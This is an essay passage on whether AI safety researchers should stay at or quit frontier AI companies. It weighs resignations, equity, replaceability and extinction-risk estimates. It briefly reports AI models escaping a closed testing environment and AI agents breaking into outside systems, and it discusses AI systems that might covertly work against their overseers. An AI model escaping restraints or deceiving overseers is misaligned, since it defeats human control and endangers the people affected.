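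Hubinger had explained his own choice in January 2023, in *Why I'm joining Anthropic*. He had left OpenAI three years earlier for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit known for its pessimism about AI. He now thought that language models were getting "quite scary" and that being closer to them would improve his safety research. He admired Anthropic's safety work, but wrote that the company was undoubtedly making its models more capable and that this did harm by increasing competition between AI companies. As a pessimist, he was drawn to bets that could turn out very well or very badly, and he saw building leading models to study their safety and influence other companies as one such bet. He called the strategy reasonable but said he was "quite uncertain".

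Those were reasons to join a small company that had not yet released a product. By September 2026 Anthropic was preparing a stock-market listing that could value it at nearly $2 trillion. The harm that Hubinger conceded has presumably grown with the company, but so has its influence over other AI companies, so the same argument could now support either working there or staying away.

### Two people who differ in too many ways

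Coxon and Hubinger share the same fear, but their jobs differed, and that alone could account for their different choices. The Next Web describes Coxon as having decided that the logic of the race was not good enough to keep working under, and Hubinger as having decided that it was. Hubinger's reply, however, contained an estimate and an admission but no argument about the race.

Even if both men thought an AI catastrophe equally likely and cared equally about humanity, the decision rule could favor resigning for Coxon, because his work made models more capable, and staying for Hubinger, because his is meant to make them safer.

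Hubinger had also put more time into the company than Coxon, having been there for more than three and a half years, long enough to lead a team and have some say. Coxon said he had been there for four months, but other figures circulated, and midian182 dates his move to July, which would make it about two months. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) complains of outright lies on the subject. Marcus rejects the extinction scenario but thinks that Coxon, after about three years inside the two companies, can testify to what people there commonly think.

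Anthropic employees have to stay for six months before any of their equity vests, or becomes theirs to keep, and Coxon left two months short of that. If the same rule applied in 2023, Hubinger passed that point long ago and would keep his vested shares if he resigned. He might therefore lose less by resigning than Coxon did, so we can't assume that money explains who stayed.

"The same fear" is an approximate description. Hubinger gave a number and a deadline, while Coxon's thread was mostly about what the people building AI believe. Coxon could share Hubinger's alarm without sharing his estimate.

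A better comparison for Coxon would be a fellow pretraining researcher who stayed, with similar savings, a similar length of service and a stated credence of 10 percent. Unlike Hubinger, that person couldn't say that their job is to reduce the danger.

### Why giving up money is evidence

"I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," Coxon told Axios. He was appealing to the idea that people should believe a warning more readily if the speaker gave something up to make it.

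Economists call this a costly signal. Michael Spence worked out the theory in "Job Market Signaling" (1973), using education as his example. An employer can learn something about an applicant from a degree even if the courses were useless, as long as able people find it easier to earn one. A signal's cost matters because it deters imitation. If everyone found a degree equally hard to earn and gained the same benefit from it, employers would learn nothing from it, however high the fees.

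Suppose that resigning would cost each of two researchers $1 million in equity and bring attention that each values at $200,000. One does not believe the warning and would gain nothing else by resigning, so he stays. The other believes it and would give up the equity to make the public listen, so he resigns. An observer can then infer that the one who resigned believes the warning. If the attention were worth $2 million to each, both would resign, and the observer could not tell which of them believed it.

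Believing a catastrophe may come does not by itself make the gesture much cheaper. A researcher who sees a 10 percent chance of dying before she can spend the $1 million still values it at about $900,000. She is willing to give it up because she cares whether people hear the warning.

Coxon's first post had 169 million views by September 13, according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026). *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) notes that Jan Leike's similar post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million. Coxon could therefore hardly have counted on fame on this scale, which weakens the cynical argument that it was worth more than the shares. He did seek publicity, since the Wall Street Journal published an exclusive interview with him 18 minutes before the thread appeared.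 But seeking publicity is poor evidence of either sincerity or insincerity, because anyone with a warning wants an audience.

He still held OpenAI equity, so he did not give up his whole stake in the industry. A sceptic might suspect him of running down OpenAI's rival, but he attacked both companies, and the temporary ban he suggested would presumably have made his OpenAI shares worth less.

### Kokotajlo's refusal to sign

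Daniel Kokotajlo's departure from OpenAI in April 2024 is a clearer case. Kokotajlo, a researcher who had forecast AI progress there since 2022, wrote that he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time it built AGI. OpenAI asked departing employees to agree never to criticize it. That May, Kelsey Piper revealed in Vox that those who refused stood to lose their vested equity.

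Kokotajlo refused. He told the New York Times that his equity was worth about $1.7 million, the great majority of what he owned, and that he had been prepared to forfeit all of it. He also put the chance that advanced AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity at 70 percent.

Kokotajlo had already left by then, so he was prepared to give up the money to stay free to speak, not to leave. He could have had both the money and a new job by keeping quiet. Several ordinary explanations for a resignation, such as boredom or a better offer, therefore don't explain his refusal. After the press coverage, OpenAI said that it had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, and it released former employees from the agreement. Kokotajlo kept his shares, but this doesn't weaken his refusal as evidence, because he expected to lose them when he refused.

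But the refusal does not confirm the 70 percent estimate, because someone who put the risk at 5 percent and thought the public had a right to hear about it might also have refused.

### What else a resignation can express

Someone who gives up money shows that something else mattered more to him, but an observer still has to work out what. Sharma, who had worked on safeguards at Anthropic, warned that "the world is in peril". But he explained his departure largely in terms of integrity. In a letter that Gizmodo quotes, he wrote of "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions".

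People can refuse or quit a job out of integrity even when they don't expect that to change anything. In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical weapons and hears of a job developing them. If he turns it down, a more zealous chemist will take it and develop the weapons sooner. Williams thought George could still have good reason to refuse, because he would be doing the work himself and it would violate the principles he lives by. An AI researcher who resigns for George's reason doesn't have to believe her work adds to the risk. Under the decision rule, the job is worth less to her than to colleagues who don't mind the work.

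Part of Coxon's complaint didn't depend on the odds of disaster, since one can think it illegitimate for a private company to gamble with everyone's lives whether the chance is 20 percent or 1 percent. People also leave because they are exhausted, have fallen out with a manager, or have grown rich enough to stop working. Axios points out that other researchers who resigned over safety did so after years of work, and presumably after their stock had vested, so leaving cost them less money.

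A costly resignation is therefore good evidence that a person is seriously worried and much poorer evidence of the exact credence.

### What staying does to the odds

If resigning is evidence that a researcher's fear is sincere, then staying is evidence that it isn't, though that evidence can be very weak.

Suppose a researcher reports a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, and an observer thinks she is as likely to be sincere as not. Suppose also, for illustration, that 2 percent of sincere researchers resign in protest, compared with 0.2 percent of insincere researchers, who might do it for attention or to disguise another reason for leaving. A resignation is then ten times as likely if she is sincere. If she resigns, multiplying the observer's even odds by this likelihood ratio gives odds of ten to one, or a 91 percent chance that she is sincere.

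If she stays, the observer compares the 98 percent of sincere believers who stay with the 99.8 percent of insincere ones who do. The likelihood ratio is 0.98 ÷ 0.998, or about 0.98, so the probability that she is sincere falls from 50 percent to 49.5 percent. Because nearly everyone in both groups stays, the observer learns almost nothing about her sincerity from her decision to stay.

The result changes if sincere believers resign more often. The table keeps the resignation rate of the insincere at 0.2 percent.

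| Sincere believers who resign | Chance she is sincere if she resigns | Chance she is sincere if she stays |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 91% | 49.5% |
| 10% | 98% | 47% |
| 50% | 99.6% | 33% |
| 90% | 99.8% | 9% |

If the 2 percent and 0.2 percent are yearly resignation rates, about 82 percent of sincere believers would still be in the job after ten years, compared with 98 percent of the insincere. Staying for a decade is therefore still only weak evidence of insincerity, since it lowers the observer's probability that a researcher is sincere from 50 percent to 45 percent.

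Anyone who concludes that a researcher doesn't mean what she says because she stays in her job is relying on the bottom half of the table. They must assume that most people who sincerely believed in such a danger would leave.

### Do sincere believers mostly leave?

Nobody can measure this directly without knowing who is sincere, but total departures set an upper limit. The venture capital firm SignalFire estimated in 2025 that about 80 percent of Anthropic's hires were still there after two years, compared with 67 percent of OpenAI's. Suppose that half of Anthropic's staff sincerely believe the risk is serious and, unrealistically, that all of the 20 percent who left did so out of fear. Then 40 percent of the believers left within two years, and most stayed. In reality, people often leave technology companies for better pay, a start-up or a different city.

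Known resignations over safety are far rarer. Lichtenberg counts Coxon's as at least the fifth notable safety-motivated exit or mass statement from the leading companies since 2023. Others left with less notice, so this estimate assumes 50 protest resignations in all. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of these companies signed a letter calling for ways to slow AI development. If half of all sincere believers resign, 50 resignations imply that only 50 sincere believers stayed, and the other 1,050 or so signers did not mean what they signed. That is possible, but a sceptic who accepts it has assumed from the start that hardly any employees who say they are worried are sincere, and their staying adds little to that assumption.

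The best evidence for the premise comes from OpenAI. In August 2024, Kokotajlo told Fortune that the number of people working on AGI safety there had fallen from about 30 to about 16 within months. Almost half of the people who took the danger seriously enough to work on it full time had left, which is close to the figure in the third row of the table. So sincere believers may well leave in large numbers once they stop trusting their employer.

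Many of them stayed in the industry, however. Leike went to Anthropic, whose founders had quit OpenAI in 2021 and which went on to build some of the most capable models in the world. People who resign from one company over safety often move to another they trust more. A long career in frontier AI can therefore look uninterrupted even if it includes a resignation in protest.

Coxon passed the sceptic's test by giving up money and leaving, and he also vouched for the people who stayed. He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" that it could kill everyone, and he had heard them say so when no journalist was present. He could be wrong about some of them, but a sceptic who trusts Coxon because he left has some reason to believe what he says about the others.

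### Speaking up without leaving

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that when an organization goes wrong, its members can leave (exit) or stay and complain (voice). Asking whether worried researchers quit covers only exit.

Hirschman noticed that people can never fully exit an organization whose product reaches everyone. Parents who move their child from a failing public school to a private one still live among people whom the failing school educated. A researcher who leaves an AI company remains exposed to whatever it builds. Hirschman thought this gives members a reason to stay and use their influence, or to leave noisily and fight from outside. He also saw that it can trap them, because the worse the organization becomes, the more they feel they must stay to prevent the worst, and so they can always find a reason not to leave yet.

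Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Anthropic's Jacob Coxon quits and calls Code Red* (2026) raises the objection that Coxon might have done more good by pressing his concerns inside Anthropic. But he probably had little influence there after four months in a pretraining job. His exit also prompted others to speak. Hubinger gave his estimate in reply to Coxon's thread, and Samuel Marks, another research leader at Anthropic, replied that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

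Statements made in such a rush are less independent than they look, because each one makes the next easier to make. Lichtenberg makes a similar point about the public reaction. Hubinger, however, was already describing himself as pessimistic about existential risk in 2023, when few people outside the field were listening.

Hubinger may have spoken against his own interest when he told the world that his employer had no plan for its most dangerous product, weeks before it hoped to sell shares to the public. A commenter on *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* suggests that a warning from someone with a financial stake in the company may be more credible because it goes against the speaker's interest, but doubts that this works on outsiders, who cannot easily tell what is in the company's interest. The reaction to Hubinger's post roughly matched that doubt. Axios' *AI's extinction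 debate breaks containment* reports that many people took the post for either a blunder or fear marketing.

Signing the July 2026 letter, "Pacing the Frontier", was a much safer form of voice, since employees risk very little by adding their names when their own boss has signed. The signers asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" automated AI development, after two OpenAI models had reportedly escaped from a closed testing environment. More than 1,100 employees signed, or more than 1,300 by Nolan's count. They included OpenAI's chief scientist, Anthropic's co-founders and, according to Siegler's *What if Anthropic is Right?* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive.

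Few people resign, so resigning is strong evidence that a researcher fears a catastrophe, while staying is only weak evidence that they don't. Signing a letter is easy, so a signature is weak evidence of fear, but a missing signature might be stronger evidence against it. Suppose that 90 percent of sincere believers would sign, and that half of the others would sign to please their colleagues. If the chance that a researcher is sincere starts at 50 percent, a signature raises it only to 64 percent, while a missing one lowers it to 17 percent. The second figure holds only if believers agree with the letter and see it in time. Someone can fear AI and still not sign because they think that slowing American companies would hand the lead to a more reckless developer.

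Speaking up may have become riskier since. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, an outside group that evaluates AI models, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a joint letter, the three said they feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

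How to interpret what the remaining employees say about risk, or their silence, depends on which account they believe. Employees who accept OpenAI's version have no new reason to keep quiet, as long as they follow the rules on confidential information. Those who believe the three researchers will expect that they could lose their jobs for criticism. Their speaking out is therefore stronger evidence of concern than it was in July, and their silence is weaker evidence of indifference.

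## Carlsmith: joining a company that he thinks may destroy humanity

Hubinger joined Anthropic when it was small and stayed as it grew. Joe Carlsmith joined in November 2025, when it was already one of the leading AI companies, and published his reasons in unusual detail. He had studied philosophy and spent about seven years at Open Philanthropy, a large grant-making organization, where he led a team that investigated how soon advanced AI might arrive and how dangerous it might be.

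In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith gave AI a "double-digit" probability of destroying humanity's entire future. He thought Anthropic itself had a serious chance of causing human extinction or disempowerment, or of playing an important part in it. He also thought that no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone, and that no company had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. The best plan he knew of was to get lucky or to have AI systems do the safety research. But he thought people would have little experience with those systems, would struggle to check their work, and could not be sure the systems weren't working against them.

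He also denied that benefits such as new medicines justified the risk. He argued that even a completely selfish person would probably do better to wait a few years for safety research to advance. In his view, the only defensible reason to try to build superintelligence now was that someone else might build it anyway.

One commenter wrote that the post "reads as a full justification for not working at Anthropic" and thought Carlsmith already knew, deep down, that taking the job was wrong. This is close to accusing him of akrasia, or acting against his own better judgment. Another reader replied that Carlsmith just found the objections weaker than the commenter did. Other people can check whether the reasons Carlsmith published support his decision, though not what he knows deep down.

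### Why he thought he could help

Anthropic hired Carlsmith to help design the constitution of its AI model, Claude. This document, also called a model spec, describes the character and values the company wants Claude to have. Carlsmith had written for years about how the motives of advanced AI could go wrong, and he thought he was especially well placed to contribute.

Carlsmith himself raised the objection that most of the danger may come from AI systems that disobey their instructions, which better instructions won't prevent. He gave this some weight, but replied that a system could also cause a catastrophe by obeying badly chosen instructions, as when King Midas was granted his wish that everything he touched would turn to gold. He added that the constitution matters for other dangers too, such as people using AI to seize power.

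This is an argument from comparative advantage, which means being better placed for one kind of work than for the alternatives, relative to other people. The same commenter wanted Carlsmith to work for an international treaty on AI instead, as a lobbyist or diplomat. Suppose he could reduce the risk by six units through the constitution or by four through a treaty, while another person could reduce it by one unit through the constitution or by three through a treaty. Carlsmith is better at both jobs, but together they reduce the risk by nine units if he works on the constitution and she works on the treaty, and by only five if they swap.

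Nobody has published real estimates to replace these numbers. Carlsmith wrote that much of his uncertainty was about whether he could do more good elsewhere, and he chose not to explain his thinking on that. So readers can't check the comparison his decision most depends on.

He also thought that a company building leading models was better placed than outsiders to study the most capable systems and publish the results, set an example of good safety practice, and warn governments credibly about dangers it had found. For example, Anthropic published a policy in 2023 on the safeguards it would require as its models became more capable. According to *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), a guide from 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to do good, OpenAI and Google DeepMind then produced similar policies, apparently under Anthropic's influence. But Carlsmith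 was wary of relying on Anthropic to do good things that would cost it a lot of money.

Carlsmith also wanted to see from the inside how a leading company develops AI, after years of writing about it from a distance. He was not confident that Anthropic was the best place for him and saw the job partly as a way to find out.

### A harmful company and a useful employee

Some critics think Anthropic makes a catastrophe more likely by intensifying the AI race, so safety-minded people shouldn't work there. Carlsmith tentatively thought Anthropic made the world safer. When he imagined the AI industry without it, he felt worse about the future. But he admitted that this comparison has to include what Anthropic's staff would otherwise be doing, and that he was less sure of his answer than he would like.

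Carlsmith did not think his decision depended on whether Anthropic increases the risk of catastrophe. A person's work can reduce that risk even if their employer increases it, and he believed that some people he knew were right to work on safety at companies he trusted less than Anthropic.

In a footnote he gave the main reason for doubt, which is that a new employee will, to a first approximation, strengthen whatever the institution is already doing. Suppose a company with 5,000 employees adds one percentage point to the probability of catastrophe. An employee who contributes an average amount to everything it does then adds

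0.01 ÷ 5,000 = 0.000002,

or two in a million. If his safety work also lowers the probability by ten in a million, his marginal effect is a reduction of eight in a million. If it lowers the probability by only one in a million, he makes the world slightly more dangerous.

Assuming equal shares is as crude here as it was in the calculation that gave Nora one chance in ten million. Nobody can measure the effect of the safety work either, and anyone who wants the job has a motive to overestimate that effect. Carlsmith is right that a harmful company can have useful employees, but that doesn't show he is one.

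He drew a similar distinction about Anthropic. He wrote that in a wiser and better coordinated world, no company would be allowed to build superintelligence with today's knowledge, but that this doesn't mean Anthropic should shut down while others continue. He thought a time might come when Anthropic should drop out of the race even if the others don't, and wished he were more confident that it would.

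A reader asked whether investors would replace Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, if he tried to stop the company from racing. Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the founders kept 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters and that an independent trust can appoint most of the directors. Outside investors would therefore struggle to force the company to keep racing.

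But formal control was not enough at OpenAI. The board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, in November 2023, and he returned four days later after a staff revolt and heavy pressure from investors. Anthropic's employees could likewise resist a decision that would make their shares worth much less. That possibility supports Carlsmith's doubt about Anthropic, but it is also a reason to want people like him on the staff, since they might back such a decision.

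### If someone else would take the job

When Carlsmith considered whether anyone should build superintelligence, he took seriously the argument that someone else would do it anyway. Many people make the same argument about their own jobs. In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, MacAskill (2014) gives the example of Sophie, a charity worker who saves ten lives a week. If she had turned the job down, the charity would have hired someone slightly less able who would have saved nine, so Sophie makes a difference of one life a week.

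MacAskill applied the same reasoning to harm. If Sophie becomes an engineer at a petrochemical company and donates much of her salary, the company probably emits no more carbon dioxide than it would with another engineer. Nobody is worse off, and her donations help other people.

His real-life example is Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis and spent the profits saving 1,200 Jews. Schindler deliberately ran the factories less efficiently than someone else would have. A capabilities researcher can't easily use the same defense, because she would have to be worse than her replacement at the work the company hired her to do.

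The simple version of the argument also leaves out what happens to the replacement. Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, pointed out that each replacement sets off a chain of others. If Nora takes a job at an AI company, the runner-up may take a job at a rival company that a third person would have had. Nora's decision may therefore give the industry almost one extra researcher, even if her employer would have filled the position without her.

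80,000 Hours, which MacAskill and Todd founded, once partially defended taking harmful jobs by appealing to replaceability, the idea that someone else would do the job anyway. In *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), it apologized for having sometimes presented the idea too simply. It said that employers often can't fill a skilled job at all, and that the best candidate may be much better than the next. It also argued that even if half of a great harm would have happened anyway, the other half is still a great harm. It added that most moral theories outside consequentialism, the view that only consequences matter, forbid shooting someone even if a hitman is about to shoot them anyway.

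Carlsmith's case for taking the job assumes that he is hard to replace, because he would add almost nothing by joining if someone equally good would have written the same constitution. A capabilities researcher who excuses her work by saying that someone else would do it makes the opposite assumption about herself, even though a selective company chose her over other applicants.

### George and the keener chemist

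In *Utilitarianism: For and Against*, Williams (1973) describes George, a chemist deciding whether to take a weapons job that would otherwise go to a more zealous man. The case is hard because George also has personal reasons to accept. He has poor health and few other prospects, his wife has to support the family, and their small children are suffering from the strain. The older chemist who offers to get him the job also dislikes such weapons, and partly hopes to keep the zealous man out.

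Utilitarianism, the form of consequentialism that aims at the greatest total happiness, implies that George should obviously accept. Williams traced this to a doctrine he called negative responsibility, that people are as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do. On that view, George has to work on weapons because another man is eager to. Williams thought it absurd to expect someone to set aside the convictions he has built his life around whenever other people's plans change which action would produce the most happiness. He argued that this would cut George off from the convictions his actions come from, and in that sense attack his integrity.

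A utilitarian can reply that George is being squeamish at the expense of the people whom the weapons will kill. Williams answered that George's discomfort expresses his judgment that the work is wrong, so it is more than an unpleasant feeling to be weighed against other effects. Calling him squeamish doesn't show that the judgment is mistaken.

MacAskill has a better reply. He accepts Williams's verdict on George but contrasts him with a climate campaigner who refuses to work for an oil company. If she opposes such companies only because of the damage they do, and she could reduce that damage by taking the job and donating her pay, her refusal rests on a mistake and integrity requires her to revise her aversion. Friedrich Engels hated his job at a capitalist firm but kept it to support Karl Marx's work, and MacAskill thinks Engels showed more integrity by staying than he would have by leaving.

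This reply works for people who object only to the outcome, but not for George if he also objects to making the weapons himself. Williams did not think such objections should always prevail. In his other example, a traveller named Jim can save nineteen prisoners by shooting a twentieth, whom soldiers will otherwise kill along with the rest. Williams thought the utilitarian was probably right to tell Jim to shoot. Integrity would be a weak reason for an AI researcher to refuse if he or she could be as certain as Jim of preventing far more deaths, but no researcher has that certainty.

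Carlsmith is in an easier position than George. He opposes building superintelligence before anyone knows how to make it safe, and his job is to help make Claude safe. He is more like a chemist hired to prevent leaks at the weapons laboratory. Still, a laboratory with fewer leaks can do more research, and a better-behaved Claude is presumably easier to sell.

Carlsmith acknowledged that good consequences might not be enough to make such a job permissible. He set out some of the complications in a footnote, but relied on a fairly strong intuition that people he knew, including Hubinger, were right to work on safety at AI companies. He was about to join them, so he was not the most impartial judge of this.

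### What a company does to its staff

A person who joins for good reasons may not keep them. 80,000 Hours warns that employees who think their company underestimates the danger may come to underestimate it too, because their colleagues do. High pay may also make it hard for staff to leave, a problem known as "golden handcuffs". MacAskill discussed similar risks for idealists who take lucrative jobs, and recommended that they announce their intentions so widely that abandoning them would be embarrassing.

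Carlsmith has effectively done that. He also published his main views on AI before joining, and planned to keep talking to people who disagreed with Anthropic. But he refused to promise that his views would never move closer to his colleagues', since they might sometimes be right. This is reasonable, but if he becomes less worried, outsiders will find it hard to tell whether he learned something or just adapted to the company.

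Carlsmith said he would keep his spending low enough that he could comfortably leave Anthropic or see its shares fall. A reader pressed him to refuse shares altogether, arguing that someone who helps judge whether a model is safe shouldn't lose money by judging that it isn't. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict of interest was real, but decided to accept the shares for now because he wanted to be able to donate and cared about his own security and his family.

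Before joining Anthropic, Carlsmith negotiated his freedom to speak. The company has to approve what he publishes about his work there, but he can write about AI in general without its permission as long as he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. If he found that he couldn't write as much as he wanted to, he would consider that a strong reason to leave.

Another worry is that respected safety researchers make a company look more trustworthy than it is. Carlsmith accepted that people would take his choice as a sign of approval, and tried to say how much approval he meant. He was more comfortable joining Anthropic than he would have been joining some competitors, because he thought better of its attitude to safety, but he did not mean to endorse everything it had done. He thought he was substantially more worried about misaligned AI than a typical employee and might favor stricter regulation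 than Anthropic did. He also criticized its past use of secret agreements that stopped former staff from disparaging it. Few people who hear that he joined will read these qualifications, so the company may still gain more credibility than he intended.

Carlsmith had no real answer to the complaint that Anthropic already employs too many of the people who work on AI safety. He called it a real concern and wrote that he was "mostly just biting the bullet".

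### Calls to quit

People who urge AI company staff to quit often argue that stopping or slowing the companies is the best way to reduce the risk, and that outsiders can do this better because the companies will resist.

Carlsmith supports international limits on building superintelligence. But he replied that such limits mostly give researchers more time for safety work, which somebody still has to do, and that people inside the companies can help bring the limits about by sharing evidence of danger. This is a good reason for some worried people to work at AI companies, but it is little help in judging how many should, or whether those who don't work on safety should.

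Another objection is that everyone who reasons "someone else will" helps to make it true. Glover began his essay on the bandits and the beans with a scientist who uses this excuse for developing chemical and biological weapons. Suppose that 1,000 people can do a certain kind of AI research and the companies need 600 of them. Anyone who refuses alone can be sure that someone else will take the job, because enough of the others are willing. But if 500 refuse, the companies can't fill 100 of the positions.

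Carlsmith considered a version of this objection about companies. The race may be a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company gains by continuing, whatever the others do, but all of them would be better off if they all stopped. If so, perhaps Anthropic should act as it wants every company to act. He replied that some competitors say they will continue regardless, so Anthropic's restraint would not influence them. This reply is less convincing for individual researchers, because reckless companies need staff and would have to slow down, whatever their leaders wanted, if enough researchers refused to work for them.

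In its guide, 80,000 Hours suggests as a rule of thumb that people avoid work whose main effect is to speed up progress towards AI that could transform the world, but it says "it's complicated" and does not tell everyone to quit. The group revised the guide in 2024 because events over the previous year had made it more concerned about these jobs (80000_Hours and Koehler, 2024).

80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* tells employees of leading AI companies that their influence "may disappear soon". Its examples include OpenAI employees who stayed and obtained commitments from the company about its political activities, and Jade Leung, who left OpenAI and became chief technology officer of the UK's AI Security Institute. Under this advice, an employee who stays must do more than Coxon's critics require, since she can't justify staying by pointing to influence she never uses.

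### Christiano joins OpenAI's board

The day after Coxon resigned, Paul Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. Christiano had led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later worked on testing AI models for the US government. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) warned that people could permanently lose control of superintelligent AI and that "most people could die". He put the risk of losing control at 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over three years, and thought that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. He joined because he believed OpenAI could reduce the risk significantly "if OpenAI rises to the occasion".

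Christiano's argument resembles Carlsmith's, but Christiano has more formal power and does not help to build anything. He sits on OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt the release of a model. In 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, an interview recorded before Christiano joined, the lawyer Tyler Whitmer worried that the committee's members might lack the will to use this power under commercial pressure. A member who already thinks the risk is unacceptable is more likely to use that power, so Christiano may be hard to replace. But he is only one member of the committee, and he has no vote on the separate board of OpenAI's commercial company.

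His appointment also meant that the government lost his help with testing AI models. He remains an adviser to its testing center, but the OpenAI Foundation announced that in that role he would recuse himself from all matters involving OpenAI and from all evaluations of AI models.

OpenAI had reason to want Christiano's reputation. Ammon News' *OpenAI adds a prominent AI doomer to its board of directors* (2026) reports that the company faced new scrutiny after its AI agents escaped their restraints and broke into outside computer systems. Financial News' *OpenAI Recruits Former U.S. AI Safety Official as Director* (2026) reports criticism that AI companies hire former officials to influence regulation. Christiano wrote that by joining he was neither endorsing nor criticizing OpenAI's safety practices, and that people should judge every developer by behavior that outsiders can verify.

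*OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that two months later he thought the risk of an AI takeover within a year was closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent. He said that AI companies should stop improving their training algorithms "right now", because thieves could easily steal the results, and that fixing their security might take six to twelve months. He stressed that he was speaking as a private citizen. Being on the board had evidently not stopped him from speaking out, though his remarks don't show whether he has changed anything inside OpenAI.

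### The harder case of capabilities research

Carlsmith and Christiano can each point to something in their jobs that is meant to reduce the risk, but Nora, who makes training cheaper, has no safety work to offset the risk she adds. If she works for the company in the earlier example, she raises the probability of catastrophe by at least two in a million, and probably more, because her research speeds up AI more than the average employee's work does.

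She can still argue that her company makes the world safer and that she helps it succeed. Because almost everything she does strengthens the company as a whole, her decision depends on whether the company is good for the world. That question about Anthropic was not decisive for Carlsmith, so she would need to be more confident in her employer than he was in his.

Her argument also depends on the company keeping her discoveries secret. Christiano said that intruders with little skill had recently broken into the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic and gained enough access to steal most of their work on algorithms. If he is right, Nora's method could soon help the reckless developers she hopes to beat.

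80,000 Hours mentions another possible defense. If researchers slow down now while the world keeps building more computers, later progress might be faster and more dangerous, because developers could suddenly use all that computing power. Faster progress today would then give people more time to study systems that resemble the dangerous ones but are still safe. Nora could sincerely believe this, but it supports her work only if the time gained later is worth more than the time lost now.

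Some work is hard to classify as either safety or capabilities research. Christiano helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's judgments of their answers. It made models easier to control, but 80,000 Hours notes that it also arguably sped up the field by making them more useful. A safety researcher can therefore increase the risk by accident. Some capabilities work, such as building an application on top of an existing model, probably adds little to the risk.

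Nora could also apply for a safety job at the same company. She may lack the skills, but 80,000 Hours says that companies find such jobs very hard to fill. If she is qualified and never considers applying, she probably isn't staying mainly to reduce the risk from inside. She may prefer her current work, or think that AI's potential benefits are worth the danger.

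## Researchers who think the risk is worth taking, or who put their own lives first

Carlsmith denied that AI's benefits justify the risk of extinction. Someone who assigns the same probability to extinction could disagree with him without disputing any fact, because she cares more about living longer than he does, or less about whether humanity survives. She can accept that she is helping to build something with a 10 percent chance of killing everyone and still want it built, even if she doesn't believe that her own effect is tiny or that her work makes AI safer.

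### How much extra life makes up for a 10 percent risk

Suppose a researcher expects to live another 40 years and thinks that advanced AI has a 10 percent chance of killing her, along with everyone else, on the day it arrives. If it arrived now, that risk would lower her life expectancy by 4 years. To make up for this, AI would have to add about 4.4 years to her life if it goes well, since 0.9 × (40 + 4.4) is about 40. If she cares only about how long she lives, and thinks AI would bring medicines that give her five more years, she should prefer AI now to no AI.

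The philosopher Nick Bostrom did much to spread the idea that AI could cause human extinction. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, made a similar calculation for everyone now alive. He also started from 40 remaining years, roughly the world average, but assumed that superintelligence could keep everyone's yearly risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's. People would then live for about 1,400 more years on average. If p is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, building it raises life expectancy as long as

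(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any p below 97 percent. If success would add only 20 years, the highest acceptable risk is 33 percent, according to a table in the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. It rises to 67 percent if life after superintelligence would also be twice as good.

Bostrom compares humanity deciding whether to build superintelligence to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. He rejects the comparison to Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will eventually die unless medicine improves enormously.

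However, a patient who agrees to an operation decides only for herself, while AI companies would be deciding for everyone. In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström criticizes Bostrom for not mentioning consent, and thinks that developers should have the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population. He also doubts that most people would accept even a 1 percent risk of an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000.

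### What a society should risk to become richer

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asked how much extinction risk a society should accept for faster economic growth. He supposed that advanced AI makes consumption grow by 10 percent a year but has a 1 percent chance each year of killing everyone. He made up the 1 percent figure to illustrate the reasoning.

Americans' willingness to pay for safety implies that they value a year of life at about $250,000, or six times what an average American consumes in a year. Running the AI for another year therefore costs them the equivalent of 6 percent of a year's consumption (1 percent of six years' worth) and gains them 10 percent. They should continue until they are so rich that a year of life is worth ten times their yearly consumption.

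How soon they reach that point depends on how quickly extra money loses its value to them, which economists measure with a coefficient of risk aversion. At a coefficient of 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, and people should keep going for 40 years, which makes them 55 times richer but carries a one in three risk of extinction. At a coefficient of 2, each doubling adds half as much well-being as the one before, and people should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57 percent richer and have run a 4 percent risk. If the AI's yearly risk is 2 percent, the first year's risk outweighs its benefit at either coefficient, so people should never start.

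Jones also considered a risk that people face only once, when they start to use the AI. The table shows the highest such risk he found worth accepting.

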